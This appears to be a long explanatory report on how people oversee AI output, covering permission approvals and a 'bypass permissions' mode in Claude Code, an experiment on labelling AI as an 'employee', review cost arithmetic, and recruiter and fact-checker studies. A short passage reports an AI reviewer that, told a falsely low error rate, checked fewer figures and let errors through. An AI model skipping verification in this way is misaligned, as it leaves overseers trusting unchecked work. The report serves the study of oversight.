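Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for a whole task. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve individual actions by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are supervising carelessly, because most requests are for routine commands that anyone would approve. If 97 of every 100 requests were harmless and users rejected the other three, they would be supervising perfectly. Plans are also easier to disagree with than commands, because they involve choices about what the user wants. Anthropic also had a reason to stress the weakness of manual approval, since it was announcing a new default to replace it.

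According to the same announcement, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode called "bypass permissions". The name makes clear that the mode switches off a safeguard, which may deter some people but does not stop others from using it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. People who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to approve actions this way (61%) as everyone else (67%). Users who gave agents more autonomy generally checked requests less closely.

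Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy people gave agents in eleven kinds of work, such as testing, planning and documentation. Consistent differences between people accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. Like the founders, these developers varied widely in how much they would delegate, even for the same work. Some of this variation may come from their tools, because different agents have different names and default settings. The survey can't separate those influences from personal preference, and it relies on self-reports.

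Default settings are likely to make the effect of a name harder to measure. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, while organisations on its enterprise plan still had to choose it. People tend to keep the setting they are given, so use of auto mode would probably have risen under any name. A fair test would give every new user the same default setting with the same automated check, but call the setting "auto mode" for half and "checked mode" for the other half. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group kept it and how often they stepped in when the agent made a mistake.

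## Are managers less careful when AI is called an employee?

In the January 2026 survey by Wiles and colleagues, 31% of managers said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its charts. These are shares of managers, not companies. The question defined AI agents as software or tools that take on tasks or roles, so some managers may have answered yes to it because a process diagram had a box for the invoicing software. More than a third of the managers worked in technology or financial services, where the practice was most common, so the figure for managers in general is probably lower.

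Companies seem to call AI both a tool and an employee. Managers whose companies had AI agents on org charts were more likely than other managers to say their leaders presented AI as a teammate (51% compared with 24%), but they were also more likely to say their leaders presented it as a tool (76% compared with 56%).

Some companies have done more than call AI an employee. In 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human staff. It withdrew part of the plan after objections, as Rogelberg recounts in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026).

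### Five documents and three possible authors

About a week after the survey, 857 of the 1,261 managers returned for an experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check and analysed the other 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Those in human resources got job descriptions, and those in finance got budgets.

Each manager read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of who wrote the drafts. In one group, 261 managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Another 274 read that the writer was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and 278 read that it was Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The documents and errors were the same in all three groups.

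Some managers missed the label. When the researchers asked afterwards who had written the drafts, 76% of the tool group and about 89% of the AI-employee group answered correctly. Wiles and colleagues kept everyone in the analysis, including those who missed the label, which makes an effect harder to find.

The main measure of careful checking was the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager caught. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. Suppose the documents contain ten errors and a manager flags eight passages, five of which are real errors. Recall is 5/10, or 0.50, and precision is 5/8, or 0.625. The score is then:

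F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.625 × 0.50 / 1.125 ≈ 0.56

A manager who flags nearly everything has high recall but low precision, and one who flags only the most obvious error has the reverse, so neither gets a good F1 score.

The managers then decided whether to ask for another person to review the documents. Almost all of them did when it was free, so the researchers offered the choice again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who asked for another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers who didn't ask kept the tickets they had. Under this rule, asking is the better choice whenever a manager thinks they have probably missed more than half of the errors.

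Finally, the managers divided responsibility for the documents between themselves, their team, their organisation's leaders and the AI system, in shares adding up to 100%.

### No detectable effect on the average manager

Across the whole sample, the "AI employee" label did not detectably change how well managers checked the documents. The average F1 score was 0.48 in the tool group and practically the same in the AI-employee group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03, so a large average effect is unlikely, though a fall of 0.02 or 0.03 remains possible.

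The evidence on escalation is less precise. In the tool group, 46% of managers asked for another review even though they could lose tickets by doing so. Calling the AI an employee raised this share by an estimated 2 percentage points, with an interval from −6 to +11. Managers in the tool group took 59% of the responsibility, and the employee label lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, which chance could easily explain.

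Managers' preferences about using AI didn't clearly change either. About 42% of the tool group recommended giving a system like the one they had worked with at least some authority to make decisions. The figure was 6 points higher in the AI-employee group, but the interval includes zero. The question was evidently sensitive enough to show a difference, because managers recommended at least some authority 23 points more often when they believed the assistant was human.

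The researchers also asked whether a company should hire more people or invest the same amount in its AI system. In the tool group, 88% chose the AI system, and the employee label changed that share by half a percentage point. The share was already so high that the label could not have raised it much. Managers' wish to adopt AI tools also stayed the same, at about 89%.

The employee label did change one opinion, raising the share who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee by 11 points, from 58% in the tool group. As in several of the experiments on human-like wording, the label mainly changed the belief closest to what it described.

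### Companies with AI agents on their charts

The results look different for managers whose companies list AI agents on their organization charts. The table shows the estimated effect of saying "AI employee" instead of "AI tool", in percentage points (hundredths for F1).

| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on charts | AI agents on charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.3 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Asking for another review when it could cost tickets | +2.2 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
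| Responsibility taken by the manager | −1.5 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +3.1 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

Among managers at companies that list AI agents on their organization charts, the group whose AI was called a tool had an average F1 of 0.44, and half of that group asked for another review. Calling the AI an employee reduced F1 by about 16% and increased review requests by about 44% relative to the tool group. It had no comparable effect on these managers' preferences about AI autonomy or about hiring people versus investing in AI.

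The 16% refers to F1, a score that combines recall and precision, not to the number of errors caught. Out of 100 planted errors, these managers would catch about 37 in a tool's drafts and 30 in an AI employee's, a drop in recall of about 19%. Precision fell from 70% to about 62%, so a larger share of the passages they flagged were not errors.

This subgroup could be affected even though the study detected no average effect. If a quarter of managers lose 7 points and the rest are unaffected, the average falls by less than 2 points, which is too little for the study to detect.

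### Less responsibility or more trust?

Wiles and colleagues think the label affects managers by shifting responsibility to the AI. One manager told them that when an AI system makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass says another manager described an AI agent called Kevin. When something went wrong, people at the company would ask why Kevin had made a mistake. A company can discipline or retrain a human employee but can't penalise software in the same way, so when managers treat an AI system as responsible, there may be nobody the company can hold to account.

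Managers who check an AI employee's work less probably don't do so because they think it is better. If they did, they should also have asked for fewer second reviews, but managers at companies with AI agents on their organization charts asked for more. The label also didn't make managers more confident about signing off the documents. "It's not that they necessarily think it's so good," Wiles said in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a trade article about the study.

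The ticket rule makes the increase in escalation harder to interpret. It gave managers a reason to ask for help if they suspected they had missed more than half of the errors, as those who had skimmed the documents might well have. At companies with AI agents on their org charts, the "employee" label made managers' choices match their actual performance about 17 percentage points more often. Asking for another review may therefore have been a sensible response to their own poor checking, and isn't clear evidence that they were passing on responsibility.

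More frequent second reviews could also make up for the errors that the first reviewer missed. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, and managers who ask for a second review have missed as many errors as those who don't. With a tool's drafts, the manager catches 37 errors out of 100 and asks for a second review half the time, so the two reviewers together catch about 49 on average. With an AI employee's drafts, the manager catches 30 and asks 72% of the time, and the total is again about 49. In this example, about as many errors get through with either label, but the company needs 44% more second reviews when the AI is called an employee.

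*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) tests nearly the opposite prediction, that people take more responsibility for a bad outcome when they work with an AI system than with a human colleague. Participants imagined assessing loan applications with one or the other, then rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100.

In the managers' experiment, people took about 3 points more responsibility for a tool's drafts than for a human employee's, but the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it may be because people using a tool have nobody else to blame. The words "AI employee" may suggest that there is someone else to blame.

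### Was the subgroup comparison planned?

A subgroup result is more convincing if the researchers chose the comparison before seeing the data. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the planned outcomes and the three characteristics the researchers balanced across the groups: field of work, how often managers review documents, and daily use of AI. It doesn't mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers planned to analyse these managers separately.

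There are two reasons to think the researchers didn't simply search for a subgroup that gave a result. They asked about organization charts before the experiment, and people may well take the term "AI employee" more seriously if their own company has given an AI agent a formal place on its chart. But the survey also asked about company size, industry, seniority and how leaders present AI, and the researchers could have come up with an explanation afterwards for a difference in any of these.

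The subgroup is also smaller than the 290 or so surveyed managers whose companies list AI agents on their charts, because a third of all participants didn't return for the experiment. If the proportion stayed at 23%, about 187 of the 813 people in the analysis worked at such companies, or roughly 62 for each supposed author. The F1 results would include about 55 per author, because 100 managers submitted no reviewed documents. The registered plan was for about 260 people per author, which is much better suited to comparing all managers than to comparing only a quarter of them.

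Wiles and colleagues plot 90% confidence intervals, but the intervals here are the wider, more usual 95% ones. The label's effect on F1 was 8.4 points more negative at companies that list AI agents on their organization charts than at other companies (interval about 1 to 16). The label's effect on escalation differed by 25 points between the two groups (interval 8 to 42). The intervals for the two responsibility outcomes include zero. After a simple correction for testing four outcomes, only the escalation result remains statistically significant (p is about 0.02 for escalation and 0.13 for F1).

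### A direct comparison gives smaller effects

The size of the subgroup effects also depends on how the researchers calculated them. Even when both groups believed a tool had written the drafts, managers at companies with AI agents on their organization charts had an average F1 of 0.44, compared with 0.49 for other managers, and took 51% of the responsibility, compared with 62%. The label's effect on these managers has to be measured from their lower figures.

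Wiles and colleagues assumed that the gap between companies with AI agents on their organization charts and other companies was the same in the tool group and the human-employee group. They estimated it from both groups together to make their estimates more precise. The assumption fits poorly for responsibility assigned to the AI system. In the tool group, managers at companies with AI agents on their charts assigned it 19% of the responsibility, compared with 12% elsewhere. Managers who believed a human had written the drafts assigned it essentially none, wherever they worked. Combining the groups roughly halves the gap, so the model's estimate for the tool group at companies with AI agents on their charts is too low, which makes the effect of the employee label there look larger.

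A rough direct comparison of the published averages gives smaller differences. At companies with AI agents on their organization charts, managers took about 51% of the responsibility for a tool's drafts and 46% for an AI employee's, a difference of 5 points instead of 9. Responsibility assigned to the AI system rose by about 6 points instead of 8, and escalation by about 19 instead of 22. The F1 score fell by perhaps 5 points instead of 7. This last comparison is the least certain because the researchers also adjusted the F1 result for managers' scores on an earlier test.

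With about 60 people per group, only the difference in escalation would be clearly larger than chance usually produces. The other three estimates are in the direction that Wiles and colleagues report, but another study would need to confirm them.

### Six months with ALEX-3

The introductions that managers read differed in more than the word "employee". Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had used it to draft the documents. Those in the AI-employee group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier, reported to them, appeared on their department's organisation chart and had drafted the documents.

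How long a system has been in use could by itself change how carefully people check its work. A manager who has supervised a system for six months without serious trouble has some reason to check its work less than a new system's. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), Qadri, Denton and colleagues interviewed 17 people at a large technology company that had given an AI "teammate" to more than 20 teams over five months. Users felt that the agent should earn its freedom to act gradually, not have it from the start. People who think this way would probably give ALEX-3 more freedom than a new tool, even if it weren't called an "employee".

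Someone who produces a budget with a tool is its author, and so bears more responsibility for it than someone who reviews a subordinate's budget. Managers who took less responsibility for ALEX-3's drafts may have correctly understood that the scenario made them reviewers.

The results from the human-employee group partly address these objections. In that group, Alex had also joined the team six months earlier, reported to the manager, appeared on the chart and drafted the documents. If those details were enough to make managers careless, F1 should have fallen in this group too, but it didn't. However, the introduction also described Alex as a recent hire, which may have encouraged closer checking. Managers may also interpret six months of service differently for software than for a person.

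Wiles and colleagues also tested whether the charts were a proxy for other traits of the managers or their companies. They repeated the analysis for managers who used AI every day, those in the technology industry and those at companies with more than 1,000 employees. None of these groups showed the same combination of lower F1, more escalation and less responsibility. Daily users had higher F1 and escalated less, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

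These checks make company size, industry and enthusiasm for AI less likely explanations, but managers' experience with agents at their own companies could still explain the difference. A manager whose AI colleague usually does good work may expect the same of ALEX-3, just as people in the study by Biswas and colleagues carried beliefs about an AI system from one task to another. The managers at companies with AI agents on charts were also less senior on average. So the study can't show that adding an agent to a chart would make a company's managers less careful.

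### How a subgroup became "managers"

The lead author, Emma Wiles, described the subgroup result accurately in the abstract of a talk she gave in April 2026. It reports the effect only among managers at companies that have AI agents on their org charts, and little evidence of an effect elsewhere (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles*, 2026).

This limit is missing from several summaries by the consulting firm BCG, where the other researchers worked. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,200 managers and reports that they identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the 18% figure. In a summary for BCG's research institute, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that humanising AI can reduce the quality of review, but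 they don't mention the null average effect. More than 1,200 managers took the survey, but the 18% figure comes from comparing two groups of about 55.

The experiment found no drop in performance for most of the managers in the study when AI was presented as an employee, but press coverage mostly repeated the general claim that this makes managers worse at their jobs. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, told readers that treating an AI system as a coworker would make them do a worse job if they were like the managers in the study. Confluence (2026), a consultancy newsletter, concluded that people become worse managers when companies present AI agents as employees.

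Other claims have also changed in the retelling, as the table shows.

| Published claim | Result in the March 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Managers caught 18% fewer errors (BCG, O'Donnell) | No detectable change on average. At companies with AI agents on charts, the share of errors caught fell by about 19%. |
| 23% of firms call AI agents "employees" (Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse*) | 23% of managers in the survey said their company listed AI agents on organisation or workflow charts. |
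| Managers were much more diligent when overseeing humans (Korn Ferry) | Average F1 was practically the same for a human's drafts as for a tool's. |
| The label increased concern about AI replacing people's roles (Rogelberg) | The label had no detectable effect on job insecurity. In the survey, managers whose leaders called AI a teammate were more worried, which is a correlation. |

Two articles qualify their opening claims further down. Krass opens with general warnings but later explains that the differences across the whole sample were not statistically significant. HCAMag begins by saying that managers review an AI coworker's output less carefully, then says that the job title "barely" changed anything for most managers. Its article covers a July 2026 version of the paper, now subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, and gives the same 16% fall in error detection for the subgroup.

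Wiles recommends that companies make a named person responsible for each AI agent's work. The experiment didn't test this advice, and managers already knew from the introduction that ALEX-3 reported directly to them. If the subgroup result is right, some managers took less responsibility even for an agent they formally supervised, so a company might have to spell out what the named person must check before signing.

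## How does a stated accuracy rate change the amount of human review worth paying for?

Human review costs money whether or not the reviewer finds anything. To decide whether to pay for it, a company needs four numbers: the share of outputs it believes contain an error (e), the share of those errors that reviewers catch (d), the loss from each error that gets through (L), and the cost of one review (c). Reviewing an output is worth the money when

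e × d × L > c

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. Dividing both sides by d × L gives the break-even error rate, c / (d × L). If the system's error rate is higher than that, review saves more than it costs.

A seller's accuracy claim affects only e. A role label such as "AI employee" could affect d instead, if some managers catch fewer errors in work they think an AI employee did.

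In an invented example, a company uses AI to process 1,000 documents a week. Each review costs $5, reviewers catch 80% of errors, and each missed error costs $300. Review saves money only if the error rate is above 5 / (0.8 × 300), or about 2.1%. The seller claims 99% accuracy, or a 1% error rate, so the company stops reviewing.

| True error rate | Errors per week | Weekly cost without review | Weekly cost of reviewing everything |
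|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | $3,000 | $5,600 |
| 4% | 40 | $12,000 | $7,400 |

If the claim is true, stopping review saves $2,600 a week. If the true error rate is 4%, a company that stops review pays $12,000 instead of $7,400. An accuracy rate of 96% means four times as many errors as 99%, though both sound excellent.

An accuracy claim should change how much a company reviews only if it moves the error rate the company expects past the break-even point. If the error rate fell from 12% to 6%, this company would save a lot of money on errors, but it should still review everything. The break-even point depends heavily on what an error costs. It would be about 21% at $30 per missed error and about 0.06% at $10,000, where even a system with 99.9% accuracy would need full review.

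Review can be worth paying for even if the company isn't sure that the seller is wrong. If the true error rate is either 1% or 4%, review is worth paying for once the company thinks there is at least about a 36% chance that it is 4%.

### Testing the claim on the company's own work

The company could review everything for one week and count the errors. Reviewers would find about 8 if the true error rate is 1% and about 32 if it is 4%, a difference too large to be luck. That week costs $2,600 more than skipping review if the claim is true, but it lets the company avoid losing $4,600 every week if the claim is false.

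In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how many documents in a row must be checked without finding an error before a company can stop checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given threshold, the company must check about three divided by that threshold. A threshold of 2.1% requires 143 documents, or about 179, costing nearly $900, if reviewers miss a fifth of errors. But even a system that errs only 1% of the time would fail the 179-document test about three times in four, because reviewers would probably find at least one error. Counting the errors in a larger sample, rather than requiring that there be none, makes a good system less likely to fail.

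Lijo also models how long a worker should spend on each check, assuming that longer checks find more errors but with diminishing returns. In the paper's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and dealing with a missed one takes ten hours, so checking is worthwhile only if the AI errs more than about 0.85% of the time.

Suppose the AI errs more than ten times as often as that, and a worker believes it is ten times more reliable than it is. In this model, the worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the later clean-up is counted. Underestimating the AI's reliability by the same factor loses the worker only 7 minutes.

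### Why a better AI could lead to worse decisions

The break-even rule assumes that reviewers always catch the same share of errors, but they might try less hard when they believe the system is good. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models this problem with a recruiter who decides whether a job candidate is qualified.

The AI gives each candidate a signal s between 0 and 1. Signals for qualified candidates have the probability density a·s^(a−1), and signals for unqualified ones have a·(1−s)^(a−1). The number a measures the AI's precision. When a is 1, the signal is pure noise. As a grows, qualified candidates get signals closer to 1 and unqualified ones get signals closer to 0. If half the candidates are qualified, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular candidate is qualified:

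P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1))

The recruiter can accept the AI's judgement or check it at a cost C, and a check always reveals the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, so checking is worthwhile only when P is between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the AI is too unlikely to be wrong to justify the cost of checking.

A recruiter with a useless AI investigates every candidate and makes no mistakes. There are also no mistakes with a perfect AI, even though the recruiter investigates nobody. Mistakes happen only when the AI is between these extremes, so as it improves, the joint accuracy of the recruiter and the AI first falls and then rises.

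For example, when the cost of effort is 0.1 and the AI on its own is right 75% of the time, the recruiter investigates 80% of candidates, and together they are right 99.0% of the time. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the recruiter investigates only 49% of candidates and joint accuracy falls to 98.4%, so mistakes rise from 10 to 16 per 1,000 candidates.

The recruiter is still better off with the better AI, because the saved effort matters more to them than the extra mistakes. The company is worse off only if mistakes matter more to it, relative to effort, than they do to the recruiter.

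Dell'Acqua also assumes in the model that reviewers who make an effort always find the truth, which makes human review look much better than it usually is. He acknowledges that this is a simplification and argues that the basic tension would remain without it.

### The experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and pick candidates with strong mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that included each person's score on a numeracy test. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, an AI with about 75% accuracy, one with about 85%, or one that was essentially perfect, and the instructions stated the accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and 8 of these included the AI's recommendations.

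The table covers the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus that AI's estimated effect. The score out of 10 combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
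| Score out of 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85%-accurate AI. But they didn't click on detectably more information.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), and the difference in the confidence-weighted score is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Recruiters with the 85% AI did no worse than those without AI, although *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that they did worse.

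Collins points out that the AI with 85% accuracy would have done much better without the recruiters, whose changes lowered accuracy to 74%. Recruiters who read that their AI was right in more than 99% of cases still overruled it about 15% of the time. Despite concerns that reviewers stop paying attention, these recruiters trusted good advice too little.

Recruiters followed the 85%-accurate AI in about 74% of decisions. Together with their accuracy, this implies that they overruled roughly half of its wrong recommendations and a fifth of its right ones. These estimates are very rough. Recruiters followed the 75%-accurate AI in 53% of decisions, and the same calculation implies that they overruled about 95% of its errors, which is hard to believe of people who are right 72% of the time unaided.

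The experiment can't isolate the effect of the stated accuracy, because the AI's actual quality and the wording of its description changed too. The 85% AI was described as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as performing "well" and making "some mistakes". Collins suspects that these words mattered more than the percentages, and suggests giving the better AI the more modest description. If that made recruiters more attentive, the company could keep the better system and change only its description.

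### Changing the number alone

An earlier experiment did separate stated accuracy from actual quality. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) had 1,994 people in the United States predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same model predictions.

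The model's stated accuracy affected how often people switched to its answer and how much they said they trusted it. The effect shrank after participants learned, halfway through, that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far. In a follow-up where the model had been right only 55% of the time, the stated accuracy had at most a very small effect after participants learned this. Offering ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference, but that stake is far smaller than a $300 error.

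An accuracy claim probably matters most before a company has its own results. A company that stops reviewing a system's work as soon as it buys the system never gets those results, so it can't check the claim.

Lijo ran a more direct test of checking, but with AI reviewers instead of people. An AI model checked briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings, each with nine figures to verify. When the instructions stated the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When they stated a rate ten times lower, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. It also tended to check either everything or nothing, and switched close to the point where checking would break even. People may not switch so sharply, and the result is only weak evidence about how they behave. But as companies start using AI systems to check other AI systems, a false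 accuracy figure in the instructions could lead to missed errors in the same way.

### When the worker's losses differ from the company's

Employees usually decide how carefully to check, while the company bears most of the loss from a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. In the model, a worker chooses how likely they are to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. If they find an error, they redo the task themselves.

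A worker checks the AI's output when the expected personal gain from checking exceeds the effort. That expected gain is the error rate the worker believes the AI has, multiplied by the chance of detecting an error and by the worker's own gain from fixing it. This is the break-even rule with the worker's stakes in place of the company's. If the reviewers in the document example bore only $100 of each $300 loss, they would think review worthwhile only above an error rate of 6.3%. Between 2.1% and 6.3%, the company would want them to check, but they would prefer not to.

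The worker's best choice is nearly always to do the task by hand, delegate it and check, or delegate it without checking. A small change in ability or belief can move the worker from one option to another. Huang and colleagues argue that this could make oversight failures appear suddenly.

A modest overstatement can do this under the paper's default numbers. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the company, which also bears 30% of the worker's effort. Consider a worker who can't spot the AI's errors at all and who spends 1 point of effort doing the task by hand. By delegating, this worker would lose 1.4 points in expected success (14 × 0.10) and save 1 point of effort, so they do the task themselves. The table shows what happens if the AI improves to 70%, or if the worker only believes that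 it has.

| AI's true success rate | Rate the worker believes | Worker's choice | Company's gain or loss compared with manual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | Does the task by hand | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | Delegates without checking | −1.0 |
| 65% | 70% | Delegates without checking | −2.3 |

A real improvement in the AI makes the company worse off here, because it tempts the worker to hand over a task they still do better than the AI. A false claim of the same improvement costs the company more than twice as much.

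Underestimating the AI can even help. If doing the task by hand took 2 points of effort, a worker who knew the AI's true success rate would delegate, and the company would lose 2 points. A worker who believed the AI succeeded only 60% of the time would do the task by hand, and the company would lose nothing. But underestimation keeps workers who are good at checking from using AI on tasks where it would help. Huang and colleagues find that underestimation reduces both the harm and the benefit, while overestimation makes workers delegate too much and increases the harm.

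These results come from a model, not from measurements of workplaces. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities from data on radiologists, but they offer this as an illustration, not a test. They also suggest paying workers for checking itself, where the company can observe it. In the model, this leads more workers to check and makes harmful delegation less common.

### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

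The strongest evidence against simply demanding more human attention comes from a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They earned money for accuracy and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted so that, for example, about 80% of statements rated at 80% were true.

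In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 participants saw this probability for every statement. They did better than the AI when it was unsure. When it rated a statement below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better on average by following it. The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work, which they tested on new participants in September.

| Who decides | Correct |
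|---|---|
| People without the AI's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probabilities | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, without its probabilities | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, with its probabilities | 74.9% |

Automating only the cases where the AI was confident worked better than either having a person decide every case or automating them all. In the remaining cases, showing people the AI's probability made almost no difference.

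People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true, but this lowered accuracy only slightly. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that showing people the AI's probabilities made their own information about 0.1 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer overall, and 2.7 points less likely on statements the AI confidently rated false. Overconfidence was a bigger problem. People would have been 1.7 points more accurate if they had given their own information the right weight, but only 0.1 points more accurate if they had given the AI's information the right weight.

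The participants were members of the public, not professionals. Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier research on radiologists found the opposite cause. The doctors distrusted the AI but did not overrate themselves. Both groups gave the AI too little weight.

In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. With web access, it was right on 86.4% of statements by itself. The best division of work would leave 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. If people decided every case after seeing the AI's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people respond to the AI's probabilities as they did in 2024.

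At a hypothetical $5 per review, having people check 139 of every 1,000 statements would cost $695 and prevent about four errors, or around $175 per error. The checking is worth paying for if an error costs $300, but not if it costs $100.

### When a better system justifies less review

A company should review less when the system's error rate on the company's own work falls below the break-even rate. The break-even rate is higher if reviewers also introduce errors into correct work, as the recruiters did. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of correct documents and each mistake also costs $300, the average cost of a review rises by almost $3 and the break-even rate rises from 2.1% to about 3.3%. If reviewers introduce more errors than they fix, the company should stop reviewing even if review is free.

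A company can also cut costs by reviewing only the documents the system marks as uncertain. Suppose the system makes errors in 4% of 1,000 documents. It marks 200 as uncertain, and 16% of those contain errors, compared with 1% of the other 800. Reviewing just the 200 would cost $1,000, and the 14.4 errors that got through would cost $4,320. The total of $5,320 is less than the $7,400 for reviewing everything. A reliable confidence rating on each document is therefore more useful here than a single accuracy figure, but people may pay more attention to the single figure. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that people's willingness to follow a model's predictions generally depended more on its stated and observed accuracy than on its confidence.

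Selective review works less well if people struggle with the same cases as the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, they adopted its suggestion in 61% of the cases where it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they were right only 29% of the time. If the company's reviewers caught only 40% of errors in the uncertain documents, the weekly cost would rise from $5,320 to $9,160. Reviewers might do better if they formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. In the fact-checking experiment, withholding the AI's probability on uncertain cases did almost no harm.

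Even a company that is right to stop routine review should keep checking a small random sample, because the seller may update the system or the documents may change. Checking fifty documents a week would cost $250. After eight weeks, reviewers would have found about 3 errors if the true error rate was still 1%, and about 13 if it had risen to 4%.

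## Have companies cut reviewers and support staff on the strength of capability claims?

Companies that cut staff because of AI often announce how many people they no longer need, but rarely explain how they worked out the number. Three well-known cases involve customer service staff at the payments company Klarna, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the software company Salesforce. These staff mostly answered customers themselves rather than checking an AI system's answers, so the cases are evidence more about delegation than human review.

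### Klarna and the work of 700 agents

In February 2024 Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

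These figures come from real customers, so they are more relevant to Klarna's staffing than any benchmark score. They could still make the assistant look better than it is if human agents handled the harder problems. Repeat inquiries can also fall because customers give up.

The figure of 700 agents is an estimate based on the number of conversations, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. If each of the 2.3 million conversations had taken 11 minutes of one person's undivided attention, Klarna would have needed about 2,600 agents working 160 hours a month. With 700 agents, each would have had to handle nearly four chats at once, which may be possible in text chat. Much like a role label, the figure leads readers to picture 700 people whose jobs the software now does.

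Klarna also stopped hiring. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told staff they would get part of the savings through faster pay rises (Fortune, 2024). He had an AI-generated version of himself present the company's results, to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs.

Customer Experience Dive reports that Klarna laid off workers, but Siemiatkowski has since said that nobody at Klarna lost their job. According to his account in CX Foundation (2026), the company used less outsourced labour and didn't replace people who left. Outsourced agents, who aren't counted in Klarna's headcount, could still have lost work.

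In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. Klarna added freelance agents but still didn't replace departing employees, according to Fortune (2025). His remark seems to conflict with the 2024 satisfaction scores, unless quality fell later or the scores missed a problem.

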